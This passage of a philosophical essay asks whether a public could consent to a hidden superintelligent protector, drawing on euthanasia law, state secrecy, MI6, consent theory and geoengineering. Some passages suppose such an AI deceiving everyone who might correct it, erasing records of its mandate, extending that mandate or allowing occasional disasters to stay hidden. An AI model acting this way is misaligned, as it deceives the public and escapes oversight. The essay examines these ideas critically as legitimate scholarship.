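- A review committee judges the case afterwards. If it reaches a criminal court, the judges should be reluctant to second-guess the doctor's medical decisions.

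While a patient is still competent, she can withdraw her directive by making clear that she has changed her mind. After she loses competence, her remarks no longer count automatically as a withdrawal, but they may still prevent euthanasia. Asscher and van de Vathorst conclude in *Supreme Court rules on the first prosecution of a Dutch doctor* that a patient who seems content cannot qualify for it. Dutch law would therefore not have allowed Margo's doctors to kill her, whatever she had signed.

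In November 2020 the committees changed their code to match. Doctors now need not agree the time or manner of death with such a patient, because she would not understand the discussion. That month the committees also published RTE's *Judgment 2020-118* (2020), which approved euthanasia for another woman with advanced dementia. Her directive was vague, but sixteen months before her death her doctor had asked what she meant by it. She said she meant living in a nursing home, depending completely on others and no longer recognizing her children. Near the end, the doctor tried several times to find out whether she objected and saw no sign that she did.

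These cases remain rare. Buijsen reports that Dutch doctors performed euthanasia on 947 people with dementia between 2012 and 2019, but relied on a written directive for only 14 of them.

### The critics' case

Buijsen argues that the Supreme Court read one clause of the act without considering the law around it. Neither judgment mentions the right to life or the right to private life, although European human rights law requires states to protect vulnerable people whose decision to die is not free and fully informed. He also points out that only a deeply comatose patient is literally no longer able to express her will. Mrs Cornel could speak, and she sometimes said "not now". Buijsen accepts that the court's interpretation may be the best one, but he thinks the court failed to show this.

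Hughes concentrates on the use of conversations to interpret a directive. He argues that if a patient told her doctor what she meant, somebody could have written it down. Doctors may misremember, and relatives may have interests of their own. He would still consider such evidence when there is nothing better, but he fears that accepting it will encourage people to write careless directives. He also questions whether Mrs Cornel's suffering was unbearable, since one doctor had found her cheerful at times.

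Other critics object to the concealment. Asscher and van de Vathorst (2019) report in *First prosecution of a Dutch doctor since the Euthanasia Act of 2002* that, before the trial, 220 doctors took out a newspaper advertisement saying they would never perform euthanasia on someone who was unaware of it. *Respect for Autonomy and Dementia Care in Nursing Homes* makes a related point about hiding psychiatric drugs in food. Residents may not understand what a tablet does, but they may well understand that they are taking medicine, and hiding it takes away even that understanding.

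Arends's defenders can answer that telling Mrs Cornel would have frightened her without informing her. Her daughter supported Arends, telling the court in writing that the doctor had freed her mother from a "mental prison" (DutchNews.nl, 2020). Wijsbek and Nys also defend the ruling, but admit that killing a conscious person who doesn't know what is about to happen "smacks of murder". Their best argument is that the directive and the patient's present suffering both favoured ending her life. But that supports the decision to end her life more clearly than the decision to continue when she sat up. Arends could have paused to see whether the movement was a reflex, and if it was, the delay would have done little harm.

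### What a hidden protector's mandate would share

| Feature | Mrs Cornel's directive | A hidden protector's mandate |
|---|---|---|
| Actual consent beforehand | Yes, signed twice | Yes, from those who voted for it |
| Acceptance that one might later think differently | Yes, in a printed clause | Possible, if the ballot included it |
| Acting without telling the person | Yes | Yes |
| Loss of capacity | Severe and permanent | None |
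| A specific document | A known disease and a place she dreaded, though the wording was disputed | Dangers that nobody can yet describe |
| Informed bystanders | Family, care staff and independent doctors | None, unless the mandate appoints some |
| Review afterwards | A committee, disciplinary boards and courts | None, unless somebody else learns what it did |

The protector's defenders could fairly cite this case as proof that a legal system can accept concealment from the person who consented. But the courts excused Arends from consulting Mrs Cornel because she could no longer understand the question, whereas a hidden protector would keep the question from people who could understand and answer it.

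Mrs Cornel wrote about a disease she had watched in her own family, and lawyers and doctors still spent years disagreeing about a few of her words. A ballot on a protector could easily contain a similar ambiguity. Suppose it permitted intervention "when the nation faces destruction and its people call for help". If the danger came and nobody called, because nobody knew there was anyone to call, the protector would have to decide whether the second condition mattered. The Supreme Court's generous approach relies on people who knew the patient and on others who check the doctor's reading afterwards. Without them, the committee's rule, to choose the narrower reading when the act is irreversible, seems safer, even though it would sometimes leave people unprotected.

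Arends hid the sedative only from Mrs Cornel, and the people around her knew about it. Mrs Cornel had formally appointed her husband and daughter to see that doctors took her directive seriously, and they could have told Arends if they thought she had misunderstood it. Arends could also have refused, since Dutch doctors never have to perform euthanasia. A hidden protector deceives everyone who might correct it, unless its mandate gives a few trustees that job.

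The public knows about the coffee because Arends had to report what she did, and she included the patient's resistance. Her report led to the rulings, the doctors' advertisement and the new code. A Dutch woman who read about the case and was horrified could rewrite her own directive. People who never learned what their protector had done would have no such reason to change its mandate.

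## Secrecy that a public has approved

Arends had to report afterwards what she had put in Mrs Cornel's coffee, but governments hide some of what they do for decades, and democratic governments claim that the public permits it. British voters know that their country has spies, and they elect the members of parliament who approve the spies' funding, but they do not expect to be told where the spies are working. If people can approve that much secrecy in advance, perhaps they can approve a hidden protector in the same way.

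### Being open about keeping a secret

Citizens cannot hold officials to account for things they never hear about, but some policies stop working once everyone knows the details. If a police force published the names of its undercover officers, they could no longer work undercover. The force also cannot ask the public to approve a particular infiltration, because asking would expose it.

In *Democratic Secrecy* (1999), the political theorist Dennis Thompson suggested a solution that he calls "second-order publicity about first-order secrecy". As the philosopher Dorota Mokrosinska describes it in *Why states have no right to privacy, but may be entitled to secrecy* (2018), officials must admit that they keep secrets in a certain area, give their reasons in general terms, and make public the process by which they adopt and pursue secret policies. Citizens who know the rules for classifying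 intelligence on terrorism, for example, can decide that the rules are too loose and vote for someone who will tighten them, without having seen a classified file.

In *Deep Secrecy* (2010), the legal scholar David Pozen divides publicly approved secrecy into three stages. At Time One, the public decides how much openness to give up. At Time Two, officials act, and the public cannot tell whether it approves of their actions. At Time Three, the public may find out what they did and judge them. A vote on a hidden protector would be Time One. Unless the mandate also required someone to reveal the protector's acts later, Time Three would never come, and voters could never learn whether they had given up too much openness.

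Thompson admits that people who judge a policy in general often miss what is controversial about a particular use of it. The biobank donors, for example, agreed to any research and then heard about biological weapons. He also admits that some policies need more obscurity than his rule allows, because even a general announcement would ruin them. Pozen's examples include a CIA plot to kill a foreign prime minister and a decision by health officials to say nothing about a new virus while they find out how dangerous it is, because they fear a panic.

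Pozen grants that silence might turn out well in the virus case. But the officials are experts in public health, with no special skill in weighing a possible panic against people's chance to take precautions. By saying nothing, they settle that question for the whole country. The designers of a protector would do the same if they decided that nobody should even suspect it exists.

### Authority that does not depend on content

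Mokrosinska argues that people authorize policies all the time without knowing what they are. She therefore thinks that Thompson, who assumes this is impossible, is solving a problem that doesn't exist.

Her argument starts from what the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart called content-independence. When a government has authority, its decisions bind people because it made them, whether or not they are the best decisions. A country needs everyone to drive on the same side of the road, and the rule binds drivers who would have preferred the other side. Citizens also disagree about justice, so they need a procedure whose results they will accept even when they would have chosen differently. They authorize the procedure, within limits, rather than each result. If a policy's authority doesn't depend on its content, it doesn't depend on citizens knowing that content either. Citizens can therefore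 authorize a policy when they know only how it was made, even if officials are deliberately hiding the rest.

A defender of the protector could use this argument. Voters would approve the procedures for creating the protector and for making its decisions, and its secret acts would then carry the voters' authority.

Mokrosinska holds that a decision loses its authority if it breaks certain substantive rules, for instance by denying a minority equal votes. Whether a secret decision breaks them depends on its content, so somebody has to know the content. She relies on committees of legislators or independent experts who may see secret material, and on disclosure once the material is no longer sensitive. Without such arrangements, a protector that stayed within its limits would have authority under her argument, but citizens could not tell whether theirs still did so.

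She also restricts her argument to shallow secrets, which are secrets that people know somebody is keeping.

### How deep a secret is

The sociologist Kim Lane Scheppele introduced this distinction in 1988 for disputes between private people. Suppose your boss held a meeting about your performance. If you know about the meeting but not what anyone said there, the discussion is a shallow secret, and you can ask about it. If you don't know the meeting happened, the secret is deep, and nothing prompts you to ask.

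Governments are more complicated, because the same secret may be shallow to one official and deep to the official next door. Pozen therefore treats depth as a matter of degree and measures it in four ways:

- How many people know that there is a secret.
- What sorts of people they are. CIA officers tend to share a training and an outlook. If a few Justice Department lawyers hear of the assassination plot, they may object that it is illegal and get it called off.
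- How much they know, including whether they know how to find out more.
- When they learn it. If the public hears about the plot the day after the prime minister dies, it is too late to influence anything.

How deep a secret is depends partly on how generally one describes it. During the Second World War, Americans knew that their government was developing weapons in secret, but hardly anyone could have guessed that it was building an atomic bomb or that researchers were testing radiation on human subjects. Pozen thinks that such programmes can be deep secrets even when a broader, public policy covers them, because the policy gives people no real notice of them. By this standard, a ballot that approved "secret measures for public safety" would leave a protector almost as deep a secret as before. Voters would have to be told that the measure might be a superintelligent guardian.

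Mokrosinska's objection to deep secrets follows from her view, shared with the philosopher Joseph Raz, that authority requires communication. When officials mark a file as classified, they tell citizens not to look for it. Citizens can obey or challenge that instruction, but they can do neither if it never reaches them. They also cannot call anyone to account for a programme they have never thought of. Pozen reaches a similar conclusion by a different argument. He says that a popular decision to authorize deep secrets would be "like a vote to give up the right to vote".

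### What a public vote gives away

Mokrosinska gives an example of secrecy by consent. A woman looking forward to a birthday surprise asks a friend, Smith, to keep the arrangements from her. Smith now has a right to hide the letter about them, and the woman has a duty not to read it, though she almost certainly knows that there may be a party.

A public that approves a protector is in her position, for these reasons:

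1. To authorize a protector, voters have to understand that they are voting on one.
2. Voters who understand this know, when they leave the polling station, that a protector may one day exist.
3. Afterwards, the protector can still hide whether it exists, what it is and what it does. It cannot hide that there might be one.

A vote against the protector has nearly the same effect, since people who reject it may still wonder whether somebody built it anyway. A government that wants a completely hidden protector has to avoid raising the subject.

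On Pozen's measures, the vote changes a good deal:

| Measure | Protector nobody voted on | Protector after a public vote |
|---|---|---|
| How many people know of a possible secret | Its makers | Nearly everyone |
| What sorts of people | Engineers, perhaps a few officials | Also judges, journalists, opponents and foreign governments |
| How much outsiders know | Nothing | The mandate, but not whether anyone has used it |
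| When they learn it | Perhaps never | Before the protector starts |

A secret approved in this way is slightly deeper than an ordinary shallow secret, because people know only that something may be hidden from them, whereas the employee in Scheppele's example knows that a meeting took place. Still, the state can give them an instruction they can follow: "There may be a protector. Do not look for it." This seems to meet Mokrosinska's demand for communication. Her demand for accountability is harder to meet, because citizens would need to know whom to question and have some prospect of a truthful answer.

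Pozen also discusses Immanuel Kant's test for public acts, under which an action affecting other people's rights is wrong if its principle could not be made public. A protector might pass this test if it still works when everyone knows it may exist. A protector that works only while nobody suspects it exists would fail, and voting to approve it would not help, because the vote would stop it working.

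Many kinds of protection would still work if people suspected they existed. Some passenger flights carry armed marshals in plain clothes. Everyone can know this, and a hijacker still has to guess which flights they are on. A general planning a coup might take precautions against a protector that might not exist, or he might give up the plan. But a government that half believes in a protector may be more reckless with its missiles.

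### A mandate whose outcome nobody announces

Someone who wants as much concealment as possible might propose a conditional mandate. Voters would allow engineers to switch on a protector if a certain danger arose, and would agree that nobody would ever announce whether they had done so. This hides the protector's existence without tricking anyone, because the ballot describes both outcomes, but it is surprisingly hard to carry out.

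Officials would have to refuse to say whether there was a protector even when there was none. If a minister truthfully told reporters in the fifth year that there was no protector, and then declined to answer in the fifteenth, they would infer that there now was one. She would therefore have to decline from the beginning. The British prime minister John Major (1992), in *Mr Major's Commons Statement on the Loyal Address*, gave the same reason for governments' habitual silence about intelligence work: ministers can reveal things "by what is or is not said".

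The treasury would have a similar problem. If the protector needs power stations and data centres, the government must pay for them whether or not it uses them, or people will be able to tell from the budget whether the protector exists.

The trigger is even more awkward, because if the ballot says that engineers may act when two nuclear powers go to war, people can learn from the news that the condition has been met. A vague or secret condition would hide the protector better, but voters would then know less about what they were authorizing.

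### What quiet decades give away

Even if nobody talks and the budget never varies, people can learn something from the absence of disasters. Suppose a citizen thinks a protector is as likely to exist as not. She believes the chance of a catastrophe in any decade is 10 percent without a protector and 1 percent with one.

A decade without a catastrophe then has a probability of 90 percent if there is no protector and 99 percent if there is. Each quiet decade should multiply her odds that there is a protector by 99/90, or 1.1. After *n* quiet decades the odds are 1.1ⁿ to 1, and the probability of a protector is 1.1ⁿ / (1.1ⁿ + 1).

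| Quiet decades | Odds that there is a protector | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 5 | 1.6 to 1 | 62% |
| 10 | 2.6 to 1 | 72% |
| 20 | 6.7 to 1 | 87% |

This evidence comes from the protection itself, so the protector cannot remove it by being more careful. To keep her estimate at 50 percent, the protector would have to let catastrophes happen as often as they would without it. If it prevented only half of them, twenty decades without a catastrophe would still raise her estimate to about 75 percent.

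But a single catastrophe would divide her odds by ten. If one happened in the decade after those twenty quiet decades, her estimate would fall from 87 percent to about 40 percent. A protector that cared a great deal about staying hidden would therefore have a reason to allow an occasional disaster. Voters might want to forbid this on the ballot, but they would have trouble detecting it.

The calculation assumes that the citizen knows how dangerous an unprotected world is, and she probably doesn't. Suppose she thinks the chance of catastrophe without a protector is equally likely to be 10 percent or 1 percent a decade. A long peace may then only mean that the world was safe all along. Five quiet decades would raise her estimate to 55 percent and twenty would raise it to about 64 percent, but no number of quiet decades would raise it above two thirds. The example also assumes that people survive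 the catastrophes and can count them.

But she would have more evidence than a list of disasters that never happened. Missiles might fail on the launch pad and outbreaks might die away without explanation. Pozen describes how intelligence analysts combine harmless-looking pieces of information to uncover a hidden programme. Citizens can do this too, and those who remember the vote would know what to look for.

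### A secret vote by representatives

To prevent this, a legislature might decide behind closed doors, so that nobody outside would have a protector in mind. Closed proceedings have precedents. Pozen points out that the United States Constitution lets each house of Congress omit from its published journal whatever it thinks requires secrecy. The convention that wrote the Constitution met in private, and Mokrosinska quotes James Madison's opinion that the convention would never have adopted a constitution if its debates had been public.

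But the convention then published its text, and the states decided whether to ratify it. Only the discussion was secret. A closed vote on a protector would hide the outcome as well.

Even when the public authorized the legislature and the legislature followed its rules, whether content-independence helps depends on what those rules allow. If they allow secret sessions on defence, citizens will expect these to cover codes and troop movements. They have no notice that their representatives might place the whole society under a superintelligence, just as wartime Americans had no notice of the radiation experiments. If a public rule expressly lets the legislature create a hidden protector in secret, citizens do have notice. But then they know that there may be one, so the closed vote hides no more than a conditional mandate would.

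Several hundred legislators would also have to keep quiet, including those who had voted against the protector. Pozen suspects that very deep secrets may be especially likely to leak, because insiders who object have so few people to complain to. He mentions Thomas Tamm, a Justice Department lawyer who called the *New York Times* about a surveillance programme of the George W. Bush administration. A legislator on the losing side might do the same, and the public would learn about the protector and the vote at the same time.

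### A public vote that people forget

A society could also vote openly and then forget the vote. Something a little like this may have happened to the British Parliament.

In 1912 an MP asked what the government did with the money for the secret service. According to Hansard (1912), the official record of parliamentary debates, the prime minister replied that in making these grants Parliament "expressly waives its right" to an explanation. Ministers kept using this formula. In Hansard (1927), a minister repeats it word for word but can add nothing when MPs ask which act of Parliament had taken the matter out of their hands. A week later, according to Hansard (1927), an MP called Stephen asked the Treasury minister Ronald McNeill when the House had explicitly waived its right. McNeill replied that the practice had been the established custom for many years, and he confirmed that only custom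 kept MPs from discussing the vote.

Either MPs had forgotten an old decision or nobody had ever made one. The practice was old, since reforms in the late eighteenth century gave Parliament more control over secret service spending, according to Funnell (2010). It may not have mattered much that nobody could say when the custom was agreed, because MPs voted on the money every year and could refuse it if they disliked the custom. A public that had forgotten its protector would have no annual vote to remind it.

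Forgetting does not generally cancel consent. If a man signs an organ donor card at eighteen and has forgotten it by forty, surgeons who rely on it do not wrong him. People who had voted for a protector and then forgotten the vote could not truthfully complain that they had never agreed.

But the man who has forgotten his consent can still find the card in a drawer and tear it up. If a protector erased every trace of the vote, the voters would neither know they had consented nor be able to withdraw their consent. If the ballot did not mention erasure, they never agreed to it, and the protector would be holding them to a bargain by preventing them from reconsidering it. If it did, they knowingly gave up the power to cancel, which is close to what Pozen calls an abandonment of self-rule.

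I think their consent would still matter in the second case, because it could answer a voter's complaint about a particular act that the ballot had described. But it could not show that she still agreed. On Mokrosinska's account, it also could not sustain the protector's authority, because a forgotten instruction cannot guide anyone, and people cannot ask how the protector has used a mandate they do not know about.

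Making a country forget a referendum would also take an enormous intrusion. The protector would have to alter newspapers, diaries, court reports and foreign archives, and either edit people's memories or wait for those people to die. If it waited, it would be fully hidden only from people who had never voted in the referendum.

### Pleading necessity instead

Someone convinced that the protector must be completely hidden could stop looking for authorization and argue that survival matters more. Gabriel Schoenfeld defends the secrecy of the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, by arguing that a democracy's most basic task is to preserve itself. Mokrosinska argues in a 2018 article that such secrecy might be justified but is still undemocratic. Similarly, breaking into a stranger's car to get an accident victim to hospital may be right, even though the owner has not given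 permission.

Mokrosinska (2022) goes further in *Necessary but Illegitimate*, arguing that necessity cannot give a state authority to keep secrets, because nobody can reduce necessity to rules. *Secrecy, Democracy, Necessity* (2026), her post on the Blog of the APA, illustrates this with an exercise from the legal scholar Mark Tushnet. Someone lists every emergency that would justify suspending the law, then imagines one that isn't on the list. The government will say that this emergency justifies setting the list aside. Similarly, if a protector could add to its own mandate whenever survival required it, the mandate would hardly limit what it could do.

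Mokrosinska allows that a community may look back on an unauthorized act and find, all things considered, no reason to regret it. She calls such an act "vindicated", a term from the philosopher David Owen, and asks whether courts or the public should give the verdict. People cannot give such a verdict on an act they never learn about, and the same is true of the approval that the "thank you" theory requires from recovered patients.

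### What Parliament knew about MI6

MI6 (the Secret Intelligence Service) has gathered foreign intelligence for Britain since 1909. John Major was the first prime minister to admit that it existed, on 6 May 1992, and it had no basis in statute until the Intelligence Services Act of 1994. (MI6's *Our history* describes the act as the first public acknowledgement, but Major's statement came two years earlier.) So a democracy funded a secret protector for 83 years without its government acknowledging it. This looks like a precedent for the hidden protector, but much depends on what MPs knew when they voted the money.

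British MPs knew that the country had a secret service. When one asked in 1924 whether the government was still running it, a minister referred him to the published estimate of £180,000 (Hansard, 1924). Three years later, MPs complained that the sum had risen since 1913, when it was only £46,840. They asked who handled the money and whether anyone audited it, and one asked if any of it was going to the Communist movement. The minister told them nothing, but they knew the total and knew that he was refusing to explain it.

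By the end, they also knew about MI6 itself. In 1988, an MP asked Margaret Thatcher whether she planned to put MI6 on a statutory footing, and she replied, without naming MI6, that there were no plans for further legislation on the intelligence services (Hansard, 1988). On the day of Major's statement, Flynn (1992), in *Secret Intelligence Services*, proposed a motion welcoming this "minute progress to glasnost", the Soviet word for openness, and about fifty MPs signed it. Pozen would call MI6 at this stage an open secret, something people know about but the government will not confirm, and he counts such secrets as extremely shallow.

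MPs knew much less about the cost. The secret service vote for 1988–89 was £113.2 million, and when an MP asked which other budget headings contained secret service spending, the minister declined to say (Hansard, 1988). Five years later, Major disclosed that much of the agencies' money had been in the Defence and Foreign Office votes, including everything spent on GCHQ, the agency that intercepts communications (Hansard, 1993). Statewatch's *UK employs 10766 spies* puts the combined budget for 1994–95 at £881 million, including the cost of completing new headquarters for MI5, the domestic security service, and for MI6. Subtracting the full price of both buildings still leaves about £522 million, more than four times the 1988–89 vote, and inflation explains only part of the difference.

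MPs had therefore authorized the two sets of funds in different senses. They passed the secret vote knowing that the money was for secret purposes and that nobody would explain how it was spent, which is close to what Thompson recommends. When they passed the other votes, they believed they were paying for defence and diplomacy. O'Neill argues that consent covers an act only under the description the person had in mind. If so, most MPs had not consented to spend that money on eavesdropping, although one who had listened carefully in 1988 knew that other headings might include secret spending.

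MI6's work stayed secret after the government acknowledged the service. Major admitted that it existed but still refused to comment on its operations. Statewatch's *MI6* (1992) describes a letter telling former staff to remain silent. According to Hansard (1998), the government was still withholding each agency's individual budget that year. But acknowledgement allowed ministers to defend the service in public. In Hansard's *Intelligence Services Bill*, the foreign secretary, Douglas Hurd, tells MPs that intelligence from a terrorist's home had saved an allied country's ambassador from assassination. He also thanks the agencies' staff for work that ministers had not previously been able to praise.

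MI6 is good evidence that a secret guardian can do its job while people know it exists. It is weak evidence that a public can authorize a guardian it has never heard of, because Parliament's clearest authorization covered the part of MI6 that MPs could see. The comparison is also limited because spies need to hide who they are and whom they talk to, while Tegmark's Protector God hides so that people will feel in charge of their own lives. That feeling may be more fragile than a spy's cover.

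The United States set up the National Reconnaissance Office in 1961 to build and run spy satellites, and did not officially acknowledge it until September 1992. Officials put its money in the Air Force's budget. A few members of Congress knew, but most thought they were voting for aircraft and missiles. Newspapers had printed the agency's name by the early 1970s, and a Senate committee published it by mistake in 1973.

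Pozen does not consider the American intelligence budget an especially deep secret today, since everyone knows it exists and members of Congress can look at it. But in the 1960s a typical member of Congress had no reason to ask about the Reconnaissance Office, and had not agreed, as British MPs had, to go without an explanation. Even informed members could miss a great deal. In 1994 senators on the committee that oversaw the office complained that they had not known the full cost of its new headquarters outside Washington, more than $300 million.

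## From individual consent to a decision by a whole society

Congress unknowingly paid for spy satellites on behalf of nearly 200 million Americans. Hardly any of those Americans had personally agreed to let Congress decide such things, and that would have been true even if every member had known about the satellites. A vote on a hidden protector would also lack the consent of everyone it affects, because some people will vote no and others will not vote at all.

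### Why the protector cannot serve only those who agree

A protector could respect some individual refusals, for instance by never interfering with the career of anyone who had ticked "no". But it could not stop a missile for only half of a city, or Ingrid's pandemic for only the people who had consented.

A hidden protector affects people who didn't agree to it as well as those who did, so unless everyone agrees, some people will live under it without having consented. Dissenters are not wronged when the protector stops a missile from hitting their homes, but the burdens it places on them are harder to justify. If it reads the messages of people who agreed, it also reads what everyone else wrote to them. It cannot exempt dissenters from the deception either, because they would tell their neighbours the truth.

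Unanimity is out of reach in any large group. Suppose each adult independently has a 99.99 percent chance of agreeing. In a town of 10,000 adults, the chance that all of them agree is 0.9999^10,000, or about 37 percent. In a country of a million adults, it is about 4 in 10^44. Requiring unanimity would also give every voter a veto, so the last few to agree could demand as much as the others were willing to pay.

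Someone who takes consent very seriously could accept this and conclude that nobody may build a protector. But if one person's refusal is enough to prevent it, people who wanted a protector might die in a pandemic that it would have stopped. Still, failing to protect someone is different from secretly watching and deceiving her, and the difference matters more when the danger is speculative than when it is nearly certain.

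### Locke's two steps

In his *Second Treatise of Government* (1689), John Locke argues that people are naturally free and equal, so nobody can come under another's political power without consenting. But he also argues that a society that needed everyone's consent for every decision would fall apart at once, because some members would be ill or busy and the rest would disagree.

Locke therefore divides consent into two steps. First, each person agrees to form a single community with the others. After that, the majority decides for everyone. Accepting majority rule is part of joining, because a member bound only by decisions they liked would have given up nothing. Once I have joined, my own actual consent binds me even to votes I lose, much as a chess club's members must accept rules they opposed at the annual meeting.

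Locke's defence of majority rule is little more than the claim that a body moves where the greater force carries it. The mathematician Kenneth May gave a better argument in 1952, when he proved that with two options, simple majority rule is the only method that treats all voters alike, treats both options alike, and lets one voter's change of mind break a tie.

Approving a hidden protector should perhaps require more than a bare majority, because voters who approve it may never get to vote on it again, while a rejection could be revisited in five years. Locke allows a community to set a higher threshold if its members expressly agree to it, and Rousseau thought that the graver the question, the closer the winning side should come to unanimity.

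Locke also limits what the majority can hand over. Nobody has absolute power over his own life, so nobody can give a government that power. Governments must rule by settled, published laws, and a legislature may not transfer its power to make them, because the people entrusted that power to the legislature alone. A parliament could perhaps employ a protector to enforce published rules, but on Locke's account it could not let the protector choose the rules.

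### Simmons: few people took the first step

Immigrants who become citizens often swear an oath, but most people are born into a state. Locke argued that anyone who owns land in a country, or merely travels on its roads, has tacitly consented to obey its laws. David Hume answered in 1748 that a man carried aboard a ship while asleep does not consent to the captain's rule by staying when his only way to leave is to jump into the sea.

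A. John Simmons agrees with Locke that only consent can give a state authority over people, but he thinks hardly anyone has given it. Most residents never learned that staying counted as agreeing, and leaving would mean giving up their jobs and friends. He concludes that existing states lack authority over most of their citizens. People still have reasons to obey many laws. Murder, for example, would be wrong even without a law against it.

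Simmons also separates a state's justification from its legitimacy. A state is justified if it is a good thing to have, but it is legitimate towards a particular person only if that person has consented to it. By this standard, a protector that saved millions of lives would still have no right to rule anyone who had not consented to it.

Voting does not necessarily supply the missing consent. Simmons imagines condemned prisoners who can choose between a firing squad and a lethal injection. A prisoner who votes for one has not consented to be executed. Similarly, a citizen might vote for a limited protector over an unlimited one while wanting neither.

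A country could try to obtain Locke's first step by putting two questions on the ballot: "Will you accept the majority's decision about a hidden protector?" and "Should there be one?" Suppose that out of every 100 adults, 80 say yes to the first question and 60 say yes to the second, including 5 who refused the first. Then 85 have actually consented, 80 to the procedure and 5 only to the protector. Few modern states could show that much actual consent. But the other 15 have agreed to neither, and anyone who says they are bound because a sensible person would have agreed is relying on hypothetical consent again.

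### Estlund: when refusing is wrong

The philosopher David Estlund tries to close this gap in *Democratic Authority* (2008). In his example, a plane has crashed and a flight attendant orders an unhurt passenger to help her with the injured. The passenger objects that he never agreed to take her orders. Estlund thinks she has authority over him anyway, because it would be wrong for him to refuse it. Most people accept that consent given at gunpoint has no effect, and Estlund argues that a refusal can also have no effect if it is wrong to refuse. He calls this normative consent.

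Normative consent is a kind of hypothetical consent, since the passenger has not agreed but would have if he had done his duty. It is therefore open to Ronald Dworkin's poker game objection. The passenger ought to help the injured, and the attendant is the person who can organize the help. That seems to explain why he should do what she says, whether or not he also had a duty to consent.

Even if Estlund is right about the plane, a voter who rejects a hidden protector is in a different position. The passenger can see the injured people, and the emergency will soon be over. The voter may reasonably fear that engineers will get the protector's aims wrong, or may value self-government more than extra safety. That refusal is hard to call wrong, and unless it is wrong, it still counts as withholding consent.

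Estlund's argument also concerns authority, the power to create duties by giving orders. A hidden protector gives hardly any orders. It needs permission to watch and mislead people, and a person's wrongful refusal to consent does not generally give it that permission. For example, a man who promised his brother a kidney may be wrong to back out, but surgeons still may not take the kidney.

The protector's intelligence would not give it authority over the dissenters either. Estlund warns against inferring that someone should rule because they know best, and answers such experts, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" He thinks democratic decisions have authority because the procedure does better than chance at reaching the right decision and people with very different reasonable outlooks can accept it. A fair vote might therefore oblige the 15 dissenters to pay taxes towards a protector,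 but it is much less clear that it would permit anyone to deceive them.

### Iceland's database of everyone

In December 1998, Iceland's parliament voted 37 to 20 to let a private company build a database from the medical records of the entire population. deCODE genetics, which received the licence, hoped to find the causes of diseases by linking the records to family trees and genetic data.

The Health Sector Database Act presumed consent. People who objected had to send in a form, and about 20,000 did, roughly 7 percent of the population. The act gave them no right to remove records already in the database, and it had no procedure for relatives who objected on behalf of the dead.

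Icelanders had argued about the plan in public for months, and the form was not hard to fill in. The silence of someone who had followed the debate was therefore fairly close to that of the board members who did not object to a Tuesday meeting. But officials could not tell her silence from that of someone who had never thought about the plan. So it would be wrong to say that 93 percent of Icelanders consented, because for many of them parliament made the only decision.

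The opt-out also protected people less than it seemed to. Ragnhildur Guðmundsdóttir, a student, asked the authorities to keep her dead father's records out of the database. They refused, and she sued. In November 2003 the Supreme Court held that she could not exercise her father's right to refuse for him, but that she had an interest of her own, because facts about his inherited traits could reveal facts about her. It ruled in her favour because the constitution's protection of privacy required definite safeguards in the law itself. The act was meant to prevent anyone from identifying individuals, but it left the safeguards largely to regulators and the terms of the licence. deCODE never built the database, and continued its research with volunteers who had given consent.

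A parliament that authorized a protector to do "whatever its designers consider proportionate" would repeat this mistake on a larger scale. Her case also shows that a majority's approval does not settle what a government may do to each member of the minority. She could bring the case because the act was public and she knew whose records it affected.

### Consenting to geoengineering and gene drives

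Iceland could at least leave out the file of a person who objected. Geoengineering, meaning deliberate changes to the climate system to counter climate change, would often allow no opt-out. If a government sprayed sulphate particles into the upper atmosphere to reflect sunlight, everyone would be affected. Yet under the Oxford Principles, guidelines for governing geoengineering research, researchers should ideally obtain the prior informed consent of the people their work affects.

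In *Consenting to Geoengineering*, Wong (2016) examines three ways to understand this demand. One is explicit consent, which would require asking everyone affected. That is practically impossible, and even if everyone were asked, it is unclear how their agreement could be voluntary when they cannot opt out.

Implied consent infers people's agreement from other risks they already accept. This requires an objective way to compare risks, and whoever had one could make decisions for everyone else. Wong classes implied consent as actual consent, but this is generous, since someone who accepts a nuclear power station has not said anything about a different risk. A protector's defenders might similarly argue that people who accept police and spies have already accepted a hidden guardian. That inference is even weaker, because police and spies have far less power than a superintelligence.

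Hypothetical consent does not require asking anyone. But people disagree deeply about what makes a good life and a good society, and Wong doubts that anyone could describe conditions for an imagined agreement that they would all accept.

Wong does not choose between explicit and hypothetical consent. People who think that everyone affected must take part in a decision will want explicit consent, while supporters of representative democracy may settle for hypothetical consent to the institutions that decide. Morrow, Kopp and Oppenheimer moved toward the second view. In 2009 they wanted informed consent for geoengineering research, but by 2013 they had replaced it with a demand for legitimate political institutions that represent everyone affected and respect their moral rights. This standard is more workable, but Wong notes that it relies on hypothetical or implied consent unless people have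 actually delegated the decision to those institutions.

Gene drive researchers have tried to seek consent from communities instead of individuals. A gene drive is a genetic change that an animal passes to nearly all its offspring instead of about half, so it can spread through a wild population. Scientists hope to use one against the mosquitoes that carry malaria, but the modified mosquitoes could enter the homes of people who objected. In 2018 the parties to the Convention on Biological Diversity called on those planning releases to seek the consent or approval of affected indigenous peoples and local communities, where applicable under national circumstances.

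The research group Target Malaria practised this approach in Bana, a village in Burkina Faso, before it released genetically modified sterile mosquitoes there in 2019. These insects had no gene drive, so they could not spread far. The group asked the village to agree as a community and did not require every resident to sign. Village consent did not settle the matter for the whole country, and Burkina Faso's government suspended the project in August 2025 after a release near another village. Mosquitoes with a gene drive could spread across borders, so one country's consent might not settle the matter for its neighbours.

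### Which body should decide

A country considering a protector could leave the decision to its legislature, hold a referendum or convene a citizens' assembly.

Legislators are well suited to deciding the details of a mandate because they can question engineers for months and rewrite it clause by clause. Their votes are weaker evidence of the public's consent, since people elect them mainly because of taxes, hospitals and party loyalty. Few voters would think they were choosing someone to place them under a superintelligence.

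A referendum lets every adult actively consent, but only by answering yes or no to a text others wrote. In Britain's 2016 referendum, 51.9 percent of voters chose to leave the European Union. They had not agreed on what should replace membership, and politicians spent more than three years arguing about it. Because 28 percent of registered voters did not vote, those who voted to leave made up about 37 percent of the electorate. If a referendum approved a protector with the same turnout and margin, nearly two thirds of the electorate would not have voted for it.

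A citizens' assembly is a group of ordinary people chosen by lot and given time to study a question. Ireland's assembly of 99 citizens and a chair spent five weekends on abortion in 2016 and 2017 and recommended a more liberal law. Parliament then called a referendum to remove the constitutional ban, and 66.4 percent of voters approved. In British Columbia, an assembly of 160 citizens proposed a new voting system in 2004. The proposal won 57.7 percent of the vote in a referendum the next year but failed because the government had required 60 percent.

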